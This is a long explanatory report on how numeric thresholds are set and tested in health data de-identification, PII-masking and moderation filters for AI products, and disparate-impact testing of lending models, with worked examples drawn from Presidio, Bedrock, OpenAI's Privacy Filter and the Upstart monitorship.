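An expert who accepts a threshold of 0.09 must also decide whether to apply it to the maximum or the average risk. For public releases, El Emam and Malin recommend the maximum, because an attacker who wants to show that patients can be re-identified will target the one who is easiest to identify. For data shared under contract, they favour the average risk across all records, provided that no group is smaller than three.

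Each group adds 1 to the sum of the individual risks, since a group of n people contributes n × 1/n. The average risk is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of records, which is 4/80, or 0.05, in the hospital example. The original table, with its group of four, passes the 0.09 threshold if the expert uses the average risk and fails if she uses the maximum.

The expert may also account for the chance that anyone tries to identify a patient. El Emam and Malin multiply the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, and do similar calculations for data breaches and for accidental recognition by an analyst. They cite a survey in which 27% of US health care organisations had suffered a breach within a year. If a thief had a 0.25 chance of identifying a patient from stolen data, the risk from a breach would be 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.07. She takes the highest of the three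 results as the overall risk.

The choice of comparison group can change the result even more. The EMA's form lets a company count matching patients in the trial itself, in similar trials or in a whole region. If four patients in the trial match but 40 do in similar trials, the risk drops from 0.25 to 0.025, although the report is the same. The lower figure is reasonable if an attacker can't know who took part in the trial. But a neighbour who drove the patient to the clinic does know, so his chance of identifying the patient's record is still 0.25.

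### Attacks on real data

The method overstates the risk in some ways. HHS notes that a unique record doesn't identify anyone until someone links it to a source of names, and that such sources vary in cost. When HHS wrote its guidance, the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. The risk also depends on how far the protected data overlap with an outside source, according to a toolkit from the Sentinel Initiative, a US programme for monitoring drug safety.

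An attacker may also be unable to tell which of his guesses are right. If he guesses the names behind 100 records, each with a 1/11 chance of being correct, he can expect about nine correct answers and 91 wrong ones. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* therefore includes the attacker's ability to verify a match in its risk model, an approach it describes as arguably more realistic.

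El Emam and Malin concluded that current standards give reasonably strong protection. They relied on a 2011 review by El Emam and colleagues of 14 published attacks. On average, the attacks on health data had identified about a third of the records, but nearly all involved data not de-identified to a recognised standard. The one attack on health data that met such a standard correctly identified two of 15,000 patients. In the earlier review, El Emam and colleagues had been more cautious, calling the evidence insufficient to judge how well de-identification works.

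*Risks to Patient Privacy* (Yoo, Thaler, Sweeney and colleagues, 2018) later reported higher rates using a different source of names, local news stories about people who had been in hospital. The researchers looked for these people in statewide hospital data and matched 28.3% of them to a single record in Maine and 34% in Vermont. After redacting the data to the Safe Harbor standard, they still matched 3.2% and 10.6%. These rates apply to people whose accidents or illnesses had made the news, so they can't be compared directly with two in 15,000. But the experiment shows that an attacker may know things, such as the kind of injury, that an expert has left off the list of quasi-identifiers.

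Language models make it easier to use such details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues had models extract clues from people's online posts, search for candidates and compare the most likely ones. In their best result, the method found 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the best older method found almost none. They tested online accounts, so the figures don't directly measure the risk to patients. But doctors' notes are also free text, with many details about jobs, families and events. Software can remove the names, but those details remain, and it is much harder for an expert to count how many patients share them than how many share an age and a postal area.

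### The EU's "reasonably likely" test

European law uses a different test. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if someone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering factors such as cost, time and available technology. Data about a group of 11 would therefore be personal if a researcher could identify everyone in it with one cheap search of another database, even though the risk calculated from group size is 1/11.

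In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whose means of identifying people count. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key that linked the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their data.

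The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify who wrote them. They remained personal data for the SRB, and its duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them when it collected the comments. By the same reasoning, a coded patient file could be personal data for the hospital that holds the key and anonymous for a laboratory that can't get it. This resembles HIPAA's focus on the anticipated recipient, but the Court attached no probability to its test.

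In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the change because they thought it would narrow the definition too far. EMA (2025), the EU's drug regulator, had already asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, to clarify the conditions for anonymity. It made that request in March 2025, nine years after it had recommended a risk threshold of 0.09.

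### Who can inspect the expert's finding

HIPAA requires the expert to document the methods and results, and the hospital must show them to HHS's Office for Civil Rights on request. The expert needs no particular degree or certificate, although the office would review her training and experience if it investigated. The standard doesn't require the hospital to publish the analysis or tell patients about it. It also doesn't require an expiry date for the finding, though some experts set one because technology and outside data change.

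Patients can complain to the office, but they have little reason to if they don't know their records are in a released file. Someone who obtains the file can check it against most of the Safe Harbor list. To check an expert's finding, that person would need to know which quasi-identifiers the expert chose, what the expert assumed about the recipient and what threshold the expert used.

The EMA makes more of this public by publishing each company's anonymisation report alongside the clinical reports. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) made a standard form mandatory, and companies use it to report the target risk, the remaining risk and the comparison group. The company attests to its own work, and outsiders can't recalculate the risk without the original data, but they can object that the comparison group was too large. According to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication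 (CDP)* (2025), the scheme expanded in May 2025 to include major extensions of a medicine's approved uses and all new initial applications except those for generics and similar copies.

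## Filters in AI products that block or mask text

A company that runs a chatbot has to find personal data in messages as they arrive, without a privacy expert to assess each one. The GDPR lets it process only the personal data it needs and requires "appropriate" security for what it keeps. Other laws, or the company's own policies, may require it to prevent harmful output. Many companies use a vendor's filter, so they start from its categories and default settings.

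### One message through a filter

Suppose a clinic's chatbot receives the message "I'm Amara Okafor, booking 88213. Please ring me on 020 7946 0018." The clinic uses Presidio, free software from Microsoft that finds personally identifiable information (PII) in text.

Staff first turn "personal data" into a list of entity types, such as names and phone numbers. They add a pattern that matches any five digits, to catch the clinic's own booking numbers. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, the software then gives each match a score from 0 to 1 and can raise the score if nearby words support the match, as "ring" supports a phone number. It discards matches that score below the threshold and returns the rest. The scores in this table are invented.

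| Text | Type | Score | Threshold of 0.35 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara Okafor | Name | 0.85 | Found | Found |
| 020 7946 0018 | Phone number | 0.75 | Found | Found |
| 88213 | Booking number | 0.40 | Found | Ignored |

The clinic's system can then mask each item Presidio found, so the chatbot receives "I'm [NAME]" instead of the patient's name. It can also block the whole message, alert staff, or record the detection and let the message through.

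Changing a filter's threshold doesn't help it catch a type of data it has no category for. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types for Bedrock Guardrails, a filter sold by Amazon's cloud business. They include names, ages and British health service numbers, but not US medical record numbers or dates of treatment, both of which HIPAA's Safe Harbor list covers. An American hospital would have to write its own patterns for those. A pattern can find a date, but writing patterns for every way of describing a diagnosis would be much harder.

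### Vendors' scales and defaults

Presidio's own default threshold is 0, so it returns every match. Companies that build Presidio into their products have chosen higher defaults. NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* gives 0.2 for NeMo Guardrails, and deepset's *PresidioEntityExtractor* gives 0.35 for Haystack, a toolkit for building AI applications. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and language models, uses 0.5. With the invented scores above, only Bifrost's default would leave the booking number in the message. deepset describes 0.35 as a broad setting. It suggests a higher threshold, such as 0.7, when users need confidence in each detection, and a lower one when failing to detect personal data is the bigger risk.

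Many Presidio scores are not probabilities. By default Presidio finds names with spaCy, a language-processing library whose models generally give no confidence for individual predictions. Presidio therefore gives all of spaCy's detections the same fixed score, as Microsoft's *Configuring the NER model* explains. In its example that score is set to 0.6, and "Bill Clinton" and "the United States" both receive exactly 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would drop every name that spaCy had found, unless nearby words had raised its score, and lowering it to 0.2 would add no names. The threshold can only keep or drop detections with the same score together, and the cost rule can't be applied to it for these detections.

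Filters for harmful text usually have a few levels instead of a numerical score. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grades text by severity, as safe, low, medium or high. By default it blocks prompts and responses graded medium or high for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Amazon Bedrock grades text by how confident the classifier is that it is harmful. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to low strength blocks only text classified as harmful with high confidence. Medium strength also blocks text classified with medium confidence, and high strength extends this to low confidence.

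"Medium" therefore means different things in the two products, and a company that switches vendors can't simply copy its settings. An unmistakable but mild insult would pass Azure's default filter because it is mild, while Bedrock could block it even at low strength because the classifier's confidence is high. A cryptic remark that might be a death threat would pass Bedrock's medium setting if the classifier had low confidence. Azure's scale has no separate level for uncertainty, so its result would depend on the severity its classifier assigned.

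The labels can also mislead. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* describes blocking low, medium and high severity as the strictest configuration. A newer Microsoft page labels the equivalent threshold, "low", as the "least restrictive". This is backwards, because a "low" threshold blocks the most text, and an administrator who relied on the label could choose the opposite of what she wanted.

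Filters for personal data may not let customers set a threshold. In Bedrock, the customer chooses whether to block, mask or only detect each type of data, and can choose differently for prompts and responses, but the request format has no field for a minimum score. Azure's equivalent, which Microsoft still labels a preview, reports only whether it detected, filtered or redacted personal data. The vendor therefore decides how certain the detector must be. Bedrock's filter also does not check the instructions that a model sends to other software. AWS warns that if the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes through unmasked.

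Vendors leave customers responsible for most testing. Microsoft trained and tested Azure's text filters in eight languages, and it tells customers to do their own testing whatever language they use. According to Microsoft's *Presidio*, the software may not find all sensitive information, and users should have additional protections. Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* describes results with the standard configuration as not "very accurate" and gives an example where better configuration improves the combined score by about 30%.

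Microsoft recommends F2 over F1 for that combined score. F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F2 gives recall more weight. The choice can decide which detector a company buys. Suppose one detector has 90% precision and 70% recall, and another has 60% precision and 90% recall. The first scores higher on F1 (0.79 to 0.72), but the second scores higher on F2 (0.82 to 0.73).

Customers know more than a vendor does about their own data and how each error would affect them, so it makes sense for them to tune the thresholds. That argument is much weaker where the vendor offers no threshold to tune. Microsoft also keeps some control over the filters for harmful text, since only customers it has approved can switch them off.

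### How many documents still leak

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It looks for eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. On PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic text in six European languages, it had 94% precision and 98% recall.

A document leaks if the model misses even one identifier, so a model with high recall can still leak many documents. If recall is r, a document contains n identifiers and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one identifier remains is 1 − rⁿ. With a recall of 98% and 20 identifiers, that is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

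| Recall | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 50 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

To limit leaks to 1% of documents with 20 identifiers each, a company would need a recall of about 99.95%.

Misses are unlikely to be independent. A thousand such documents contain 20,000 identifiers, and at 98% recall the model misses 400 of them. If every miss fell in a different document, 400 documents would leak. If all the misses fell in a few documents where the model failed completely, perhaps because it didn't recognise their naming conventions, as few as 20 would leak. Clustering reduces the number of documents that leak but concentrates the harm on fewer people.

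The 98% is also measured per token (a word or part of a word that a model processes) rather than per whole identifier. OpenAI's separate figures for the six languages average about 96% recall. They appear to be measured per whole identifier, because they are consistent with the combined score that OpenAI reports on that basis. At 96%, the share of documents with at least one error would rise from 33% to 56%. Some of those errors are probably harmless, such as a mask that also covers a neighbouring comma, so the share of documents with a real leak may be between 33% and 56%.

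### Why blocking and masking need different thresholds

Suppose a message contains five identifiers and the detector has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the company masks what the detector finds, 67% of such messages will still contain an identifier. If it blocks any message with at least one detection, a message gets through only when the detector misses all five, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

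False positives are a bigger problem for blocking than for masking. If each phrase in a harmless 30-phrase message has a 1% chance of triggering the detector, about 26% of such messages will contain a false positive. A company that masks text will usually hide one phrase in each of these messages and deliver the rest, but a company that blocks will refuse the whole message.

A company can therefore often use a higher threshold for blocking than for masking. The cost rule supports this. If missing an identifier is nine times as bad as masking a harmless phrase, the masking threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If wrongly blocking a message is as bad as missing an identifier, the blocking threshold should be 0.5. A high blocking threshold is harder to justify when a message's only identifier is a password, because the detector has one chance to catch it and missing it could be very damaging.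 Since Bedrock allows a different action for each type of identifier, a company could block passwords, mask names and only record ages.

For alerts, as for posts sent to human moderators, the threshold depends largely on how many items staff can check in a day.

Masking too much text also causes problems, and OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes an apparent example. OpenAI shows an email from a Maya Chen about a product launch, before and after masking. The model hides her name, email address and phone number, but also the launch date and the number of a project file. The launch date hardly fits OpenAI's definition of a private date, which is one that identifies a private person. Readers of the masked email would not learn when the product was due, which was the main thing the email was sent to tell them. OpenAI warns that excess redaction can remove context that people need for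 reviews, audits and decisions.

### What the evaluations found

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter under several conditions, and the results varied widely.

| Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94% | 98% |
| Legal and medical questions, untuned model | 41% | 80% |
| Legal and medical questions, after further training | 96% | 96% |
| Synthetic Portuguese | 94% | 93% |
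| Synthetic Japanese | 90% | 87% |
| Synthetic Hausa | 72% | 80% |
| English, with a clue before the identifier | 95% | 86% |
| English, identifier alone | 82% | 58% |

The model found 92% of phone numbers that came after a clue, meaning a phrase such as "my home landline number", and 32% of those that didn't. A customer who answers a chatbot's request for her phone number may well type only the digits. If the filter reads each message separately, the text it checks would then contain no clue.

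The untuned model's precision on legal and medical questions was poor partly because that dataset labels only information about the person asking the question. If the model masked the name of the person's landlord, the test counted it as an error, although many privacy officers would want that name masked. OpenAI taught the model the dataset's policy by training it on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, which raised both figures to 96%. To do the same, a company would need examples labelled according to its own policy.

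OpenAI also checked the benchmark's labels. A language model reviewed text that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled, and found about 10,000 missing labels. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. Excluding all the cases with missing labels raised precision to 97%. The review did not look for identifiers that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed, so the true recall could be lower than 98%.

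Unequal treatment seems most likely with names, and there is little published evidence on them. OpenAI lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the things its model may miss, but the only figures it gives for a type of name come from a test of 24 very short ones, such as "J. Lin". A hospital can't tell from this whether the filter protects patients with Nigerian names as well as those with English ones.

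Privacy Filter has scored lower in outside tests than in OpenAI's own. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports that Privacy Filter found 64% to 67% of identifiers in legal and medical text, with a precision of 25% to 27%. The competing detector found 72% in legal text and 68% in medical text. The test required exact matches, while OpenAI gave credit for each token, so the scoring may explain part of the gap with OpenAI's figures. Developers had been able to use Privacy Filter commercially since April, but in August *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages, noted that nobody had yet tested the model systematically across languages and subject areas.

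Combined scores can also hide the worst failures. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that Presidio had a recall of only 7% for the most sensitive information, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, two general-purpose language models. Presidio found 2% of identifiers that the writer gave only in part. However, the sensitivity ratings are not very reliable. Raters agreed on 90.5% of them, but scored only 0.25 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement.

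All eight systems tested on *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several datasets, did badly. Presidio came first with an F1 of 0.14, but this is weaker evidence about Presidio than it seems. A detection counted only if both its boundaries and its category matched the label, and seven of the eight systems never correctly identified the most common category, "financial entity". One specialised system had a precision of 70% but a recall of 2%, so a buyer who looked only at precision would have chosen it.

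Most of these tests compare detectors at their makers' default settings, so a detector with a cautious default can look weak. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) avoids this by comparing detectors at the same false positive rate, 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The better detector is then the one that finds more personal information. The rate is also easier to interpret because it is measured on the kind of text a chatbot filter handles.

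### Moderators that read a written policy

Some companies now give a language model the written policy and ask whether a post breaks it. This can replace a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples, and the policy's wording then largely determines the cutoff. Suppose a policy prohibits "threats of violence" and someone writes, "He needs to be taught a lesson." The model might leave this up, but might remove it if the policy prohibited "anything that could be read as a threat". The broader wording works like a lower threshold, but measuring the size of the effect requires running both versions on the same posts.

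Written policies have an advantage over numeric thresholds because people who have never seen a classifier score can read the wording and object to it. But the wording alone doesn't determine the cutoff. If the vendor updates the model, the new version may apply the same wording more strictly.

This makes it hard to compare two models. Suppose one catches 80% of threats and wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts, while the other catches 60% and wrongly removes 2%. If the second were made strict enough to wrongly remove 10% as well, it might catch 90% of threats or only 70%, so the default results don't show which is better. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study judges, which are language models that assess text against a criterion. They describe judges compared at their default settings as "two arbitrary points on two different curves", and prove that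 one judge can look more sensitive at its default even though the other is better at every matched setting.

Companies that reach a model through a vendor's interface usually can't see or change its decision threshold. Chen and colleagues propose asking the model for a graded score instead of a yes or no, then applying a separate cutoff. A platform could ask for a rating from 0 to 100 and remove posts rated 80 or more. It could then vary the cutoff and compare two models at the same rate of wrongful removals. If a model only answers 0, 50 or 100, the platform has few cutoffs to choose from. The ratings also can't be treated as probabilities unless someone has checked them against labelled posts.

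Chen and colleagues used this method to test seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made some edits that should not have changed the verdict, such as rewording a sentence, and others that should have, such as deleting "may". At cutoffs where the judges' verdicts stayed the same after about 95% of the harmless edits, they changed after only 32% of the edits that mattered. A moderator could likewise give consistent answers and still miss most of the changes that turn an acceptable post into a violation.

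All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had come to cover more situations than when it had become more certain. Moderation policies often depend on changes in certainty, such as the difference between "someone might hit you" and "I will hit you". The study didn't test threats, so a platform would have to repeat the experiment with its own policy before drawing conclusions about its moderator.

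Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models to enforce its rules. The Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts, opened an inquiry into such systems on 1 October. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also lists risks such as bias, invented facts, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and unreliability in a crisis.

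The Board asked the public how such moderators compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how users should be able to appeal, and how to test and audit the systems. It did not ask directly about thresholds or about what happens when the wording of a policy changes. The Board has had early access to Meta's system, so it is better placed than most outsiders to assess it. Because that access is confidential, readers of the Board's eventual report may be unable to check its findings about Meta.

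CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, sent the Board an example of coded language. An AI-generated video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz carried the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A policy that banned only explicit slurs would miss the video, but banning the emoji would also catch posts about children's lunches. A language model that understands the context might do better than either policy, but the Board would need test cases like this one to measure how often.

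### Checking a filter without keeping the text

The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, a principle called data minimisation. It also requires them to be able to show that they comply. The two duties conflict when a company checks its masking, because the obvious way is to compare the masked text with the original, which contains the data that the masking was supposed to remove.

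If a Bedrock customer turns on logging of requests to the model, AWS stores the original request even if the filter masked it. The filter's report on what it found also contains the original value, so that the customer's software can use it. A company could therefore mask every phone number it sends to the model and still accumulate phone numbers in its logs. AWS offers a separate tool for masking logs, which the company has to set up. Presidio doesn't log its decisions unless a developer turns logging on, which protects privacy but leaves no record to check if someone later asks why a name got through.

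A company can check for leaks without keeping the originals, because an identifier the filter missed is still in the masked text. Suppose the clinic's staff read 40 masked documents containing 784 masks and find 16 identifiers that should have been hidden. If all the masks were correct, recall was 784 out of 800, or 98%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point if misses are independent. Measuring recall as precisely for Hausa speakers would take a similar sample of documents in Hausa.

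Over-masking is harder to check this way. A "[DATE]" mask may cover a birthday or a product launch, and the surrounding text doesn't always show which. To measure precision, the clinic could keep a small random sample of originals for a few weeks, let only two or three people see them, and then delete the text and keep the counts. Synthetic documents would avoid the privacy problem, but results on one kind of text may not hold for another. Privacy Filter's recall was 98% on one synthetic dataset and 80% on another.

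The clinic can also log the type, position and score of each detection, along with the threshold and software version, without storing the detected words. An auditor could use this log to check which settings applied on a given day, but not what the filter missed or whether the masks were right. If the clinic had already deleted its sample of originals, an outside auditor would have to trust the staff's counts or ask the clinic to collect a new sample.

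## US lending law and the numbers used to test for discrimination

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender rejects anyone who scores below a cutoff. US law has never set that cutoff. But for almost fifty years a federal regulation treated lending criteria as potentially unlawful if they excluded more people of one race or sex than another without good reason, and lenders developed numerical tests to check whether theirs did. In July 2026 a new rule removed that part of the regulation.

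### The effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Treating people differently because of one of these characteristics, which lawyers call disparate treatment, clearly breaks the Act. The effects test dealt with disparate impact, which occurs when a lender applies a neutral criterion to everyone but the criterion excludes one group more than another.

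The effects test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that an employer's neutral policies could be unlawful because of their effects. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act named *Griggs* as a guide for credit cases, and in 1977 the Federal Reserve put the test into Regulation B, its rules under the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over most of the rule-writing in 2011.

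Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports by a civil rights law firm, breaks the test into three questions:

1. Does the practice disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, is there a less discriminatory alternative that would also serve that need?

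A practice that harmed one group more was unlawful if it served no legitimate need, or if the lender could have met the need with a less discriminatory alternative. The regulation didn't specify how large a difference had to be to count, or how well the alternative had to perform. The only test in its official commentary was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means.

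### Turning unequal effects into a ratio

Testers commonly use the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group or a reference group. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal employment guidelines, under which agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. It is only a rule of thumb, and courts have found adverse impact in employment cases where some ratios were above 0.80.

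Suppose a lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. It approves everyone with a credit score of at least 660 and is considering lowering the cutoff to 640.

| | Cutoff of 660 | Cutoff of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 450 (45%) | 560 (56%) |
| White applicants approved | 600 (60%) | 680 (68%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Borrowers who default | 63 of 1,050 (6.0%) | 101 of 1,240 (8.1%) |

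The lower cutoff passes the four-fifths rule but leads to more defaults. The lender makes 190 more loans, and 38 of those borrowers (20%) default, because people just below the old cutoff are riskier than most of those above it. The other 152 repay. If the lender loses less than four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the extra loans increase its profit, and the higher cutoff would be hard to defend. If it loses more, it can argue that the lower cutoff doesn't meet its business need. Some of the new borrowers are also worse off, because defaulting damages their credit records.

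The ratio improves only when it compares approval rates. At the higher cutoff, the lender refuses 55% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants. At the lower cutoff, it refuses 44% and 32%. Black applicants are 1.375 times as likely to be refused at both cutoffs, although the gap narrows from 15 to 12 percentage points. All three measures are correct, but a lender that reports only the adverse impact ratio will appear to have made more progress than one that reports the ratio of refusal rates.

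A low ratio can also arise by chance, so testers check whether the gap in approval rates is statistically significant, which usually means more than two standard deviations from zero. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 45% and 60% is nearly seven standard deviations from zero. With 20 in each group (9 approvals against 12), the same gap is less than one standard deviation from zero.

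Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a lender has 100,000 applicants in each group and approves 59.5% of one and 60% of the other, the difference is statistically significant even though the ratio of the approval rates is 0.99. Many lenders therefore look for alternatives only when a gap is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. Courts disagree about whether someone suing a lender has to show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

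### How Upstart's model refused applicants

Lenders rarely let outsiders publish tests of their models. Upstart, whose model assesses personal loan applicants for banks and other lenders, is an exception. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could raise prices for people who had attended universities serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. In December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor and publish the results. Upstart could reject the monitor's recommendations.

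Upstart had already stopped grouping universities by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' income instead, and adjusted the figures so that universities serving mainly one minority group scored the same on average as the rest. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results don't show whether the changes helped.

Relman Colfax's second report (2021) describes how Upstart used a model's predictions to refuse loan applicants. The model estimated each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early, and a pricing program turned these estimates into an interest rate. Each lender had set a maximum rate, and Upstart turned down any applicant whose rate exceeded the maximum of every lender she was eligible for. So although the lenders chose the cutoffs, Upstart's model largely determined which applicants exceeded them.

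The monitor pointed out that a lender with a low maximum rate may refuse more people, which widens the gap in approvals. A lender with a high maximum approves more people but charges some of them more, so the gap appears in prices instead. The monitor used a large lender with the highest maximum for its tests, so the gap in approvals may have been wider at lenders with lower maximums.

Upstart didn't know its applicants' race, so it estimated race from their surnames and addresses. The monitor used those estimates. If someone had a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white, the monitor counted half of that person in each group. Sex was estimated from first names, with a cutoff of 80% probability. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, so the monitor did not test how the model treated those applicants.

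### The monitor's limits

The monitor set its own limits, based partly on those many financial institutions already used. It treated a statistically significant gap in approvals as large enough to matter if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation across all applicants, and set a limit of 0.30. If one group paid 22% on average, another paid 20%, and the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, the result would be 0.25, which is within the limit.

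It gave two reasons for preferring 0.90 to the four-fifths rule. First, an employer may struggle to predict the effects of a different hiring test, but a lender can retrain an automated model and measure the effects fairly easily, so it makes sense for lenders to search for alternatives more often. Second, many financial institutions already used 0.90 in their own checks.

The monitor argued that a limit of this kind also makes more alternatives acceptable. Suppose a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A tester who rejected any model that lowered any group's ratio would reject this one. Under the monitor's rules it could pass, because the ratio for women remains well above 0.90. The same limit can rule out a large improvement. If a model raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.80 to 0.95 but lowered the ratio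 for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to 0.89, and the new gap was statistically significant, the monitor would not recommend it.

In early 2021 Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, and women at a lower rate than men. Only the Black-to-white ratio of approval rates was below 0.90, and it was still below 0.90 in early 2022. The public reports don't give the exact ratios, so readers can't tell whether the model would also have failed the four-fifths rule. None of the differences in interest rates exceeded 0.30.

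A ratio below 0.90 meant that the monitor would look for a less discriminatory model, not that Upstart had broken the law.

### The alternative model

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes the search. The monitor tried many combinations of the variables in Upstart's model, adjusted the training settings, and retrained it. For each version, it measured the gaps between groups and the error in predicting default and early repayment. The report discusses two versions in detail.

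| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Improves more, to at least 0.90 |
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It wouldn't have recommended Model 4, even though Model 4 was the only one of the two that it described as bringing every group up to 0.90. The 0.90 limit determined when the monitor searched for an alternative, but an alternative did not have to reach it. The recommendation depended instead on how much extra error Upstart could be expected to accept.

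The monitor answered this by looking at the uncertainty in Upstart's own estimate of error. Upstart divides its past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one part and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has tested the model on every part, then averages the errors. The monitor calculated that, with five parts, the average had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise with similar loans, the new average would fall within 10 points of the old one about 68% of the time.

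The monitor reasoned that when Upstart deployed its model, it accepted that the real error could easily be 10 points higher than the estimate, so it could hardly reject a less discriminatory model whose estimated error was within the same range. The monitor could have used the 95% range of 20 points, under which Model 4 would have been acceptable, but thought the narrower range was easier to defend.

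The monitor also tested a simplified version of the model on later loans. This version had been 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from 2014 to 2018, but it was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor treated this result with some caution because it had used data up to early 2021 to choose which variables to drop, so the simplified version had benefited from information about the loans it was supposed to predict.

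### The impasse over accuracy

Upstart rejected the uncertainty range and argued that the right method was to test both models on the same loans and look at the difference between them. The two methods can disagree.

| Error on each part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 480 | 500 | 520 | 490 | 510 | 500 |
| Alternative | 484 | 506 | 525 | 494 | 516 | 505 |

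The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative, which is 5 points worse on average, is good enough under the monitor's method. It fails under Upstart's method because it is 4 to 6 points worse on every part of the data, which is very unlikely to be chance. On the statistics alone, Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because some parts contain loans that are harder to predict. Those loans raise both models' errors, which is no reason to think the models are equally good.

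But the monitor argued that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. Upstart had trained its existing model to minimise this particular error, so almost any alternative would do slightly worse, and with enough data Upstart's method would detect even a trivial loss. A lender that insisted on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model. The monitor warned that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

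The uncertainty range is a poor measure of what matters to a business, because it shrinks as the lender runs more tests. With the 15 or more tests that Upstart normally used, the monitor put the range at about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed at that level. A lender with little data would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy than one with a lot of data, even if the loss cost them both the same. Some lenders avoid this by fixing a tolerance in advance, such as a 5% drop in their usual measure of accuracy. Upstart generally didn't update its model for a gain of less than 1 point, because a smaller gain didn't justify the cost. That suggests it cared about differences much smaller than 5 or 10 points.

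Upstart also had a commercial argument, because it depends on money from lenders and investors, who choose it for the accuracy of its predictions. A 3.6% fall in their expected profit may not be trivial, and the monitor accepted that a court might count it against Model 2. But that estimate assumed that the existing model's predictions were correct, which put any other model at a disadvantage. On one set of past loans, all three models had predicted more defaults than occurred. Nobody knew how many of the people Upstart had refused would have repaid. When the monitor left out early repayment, Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model.

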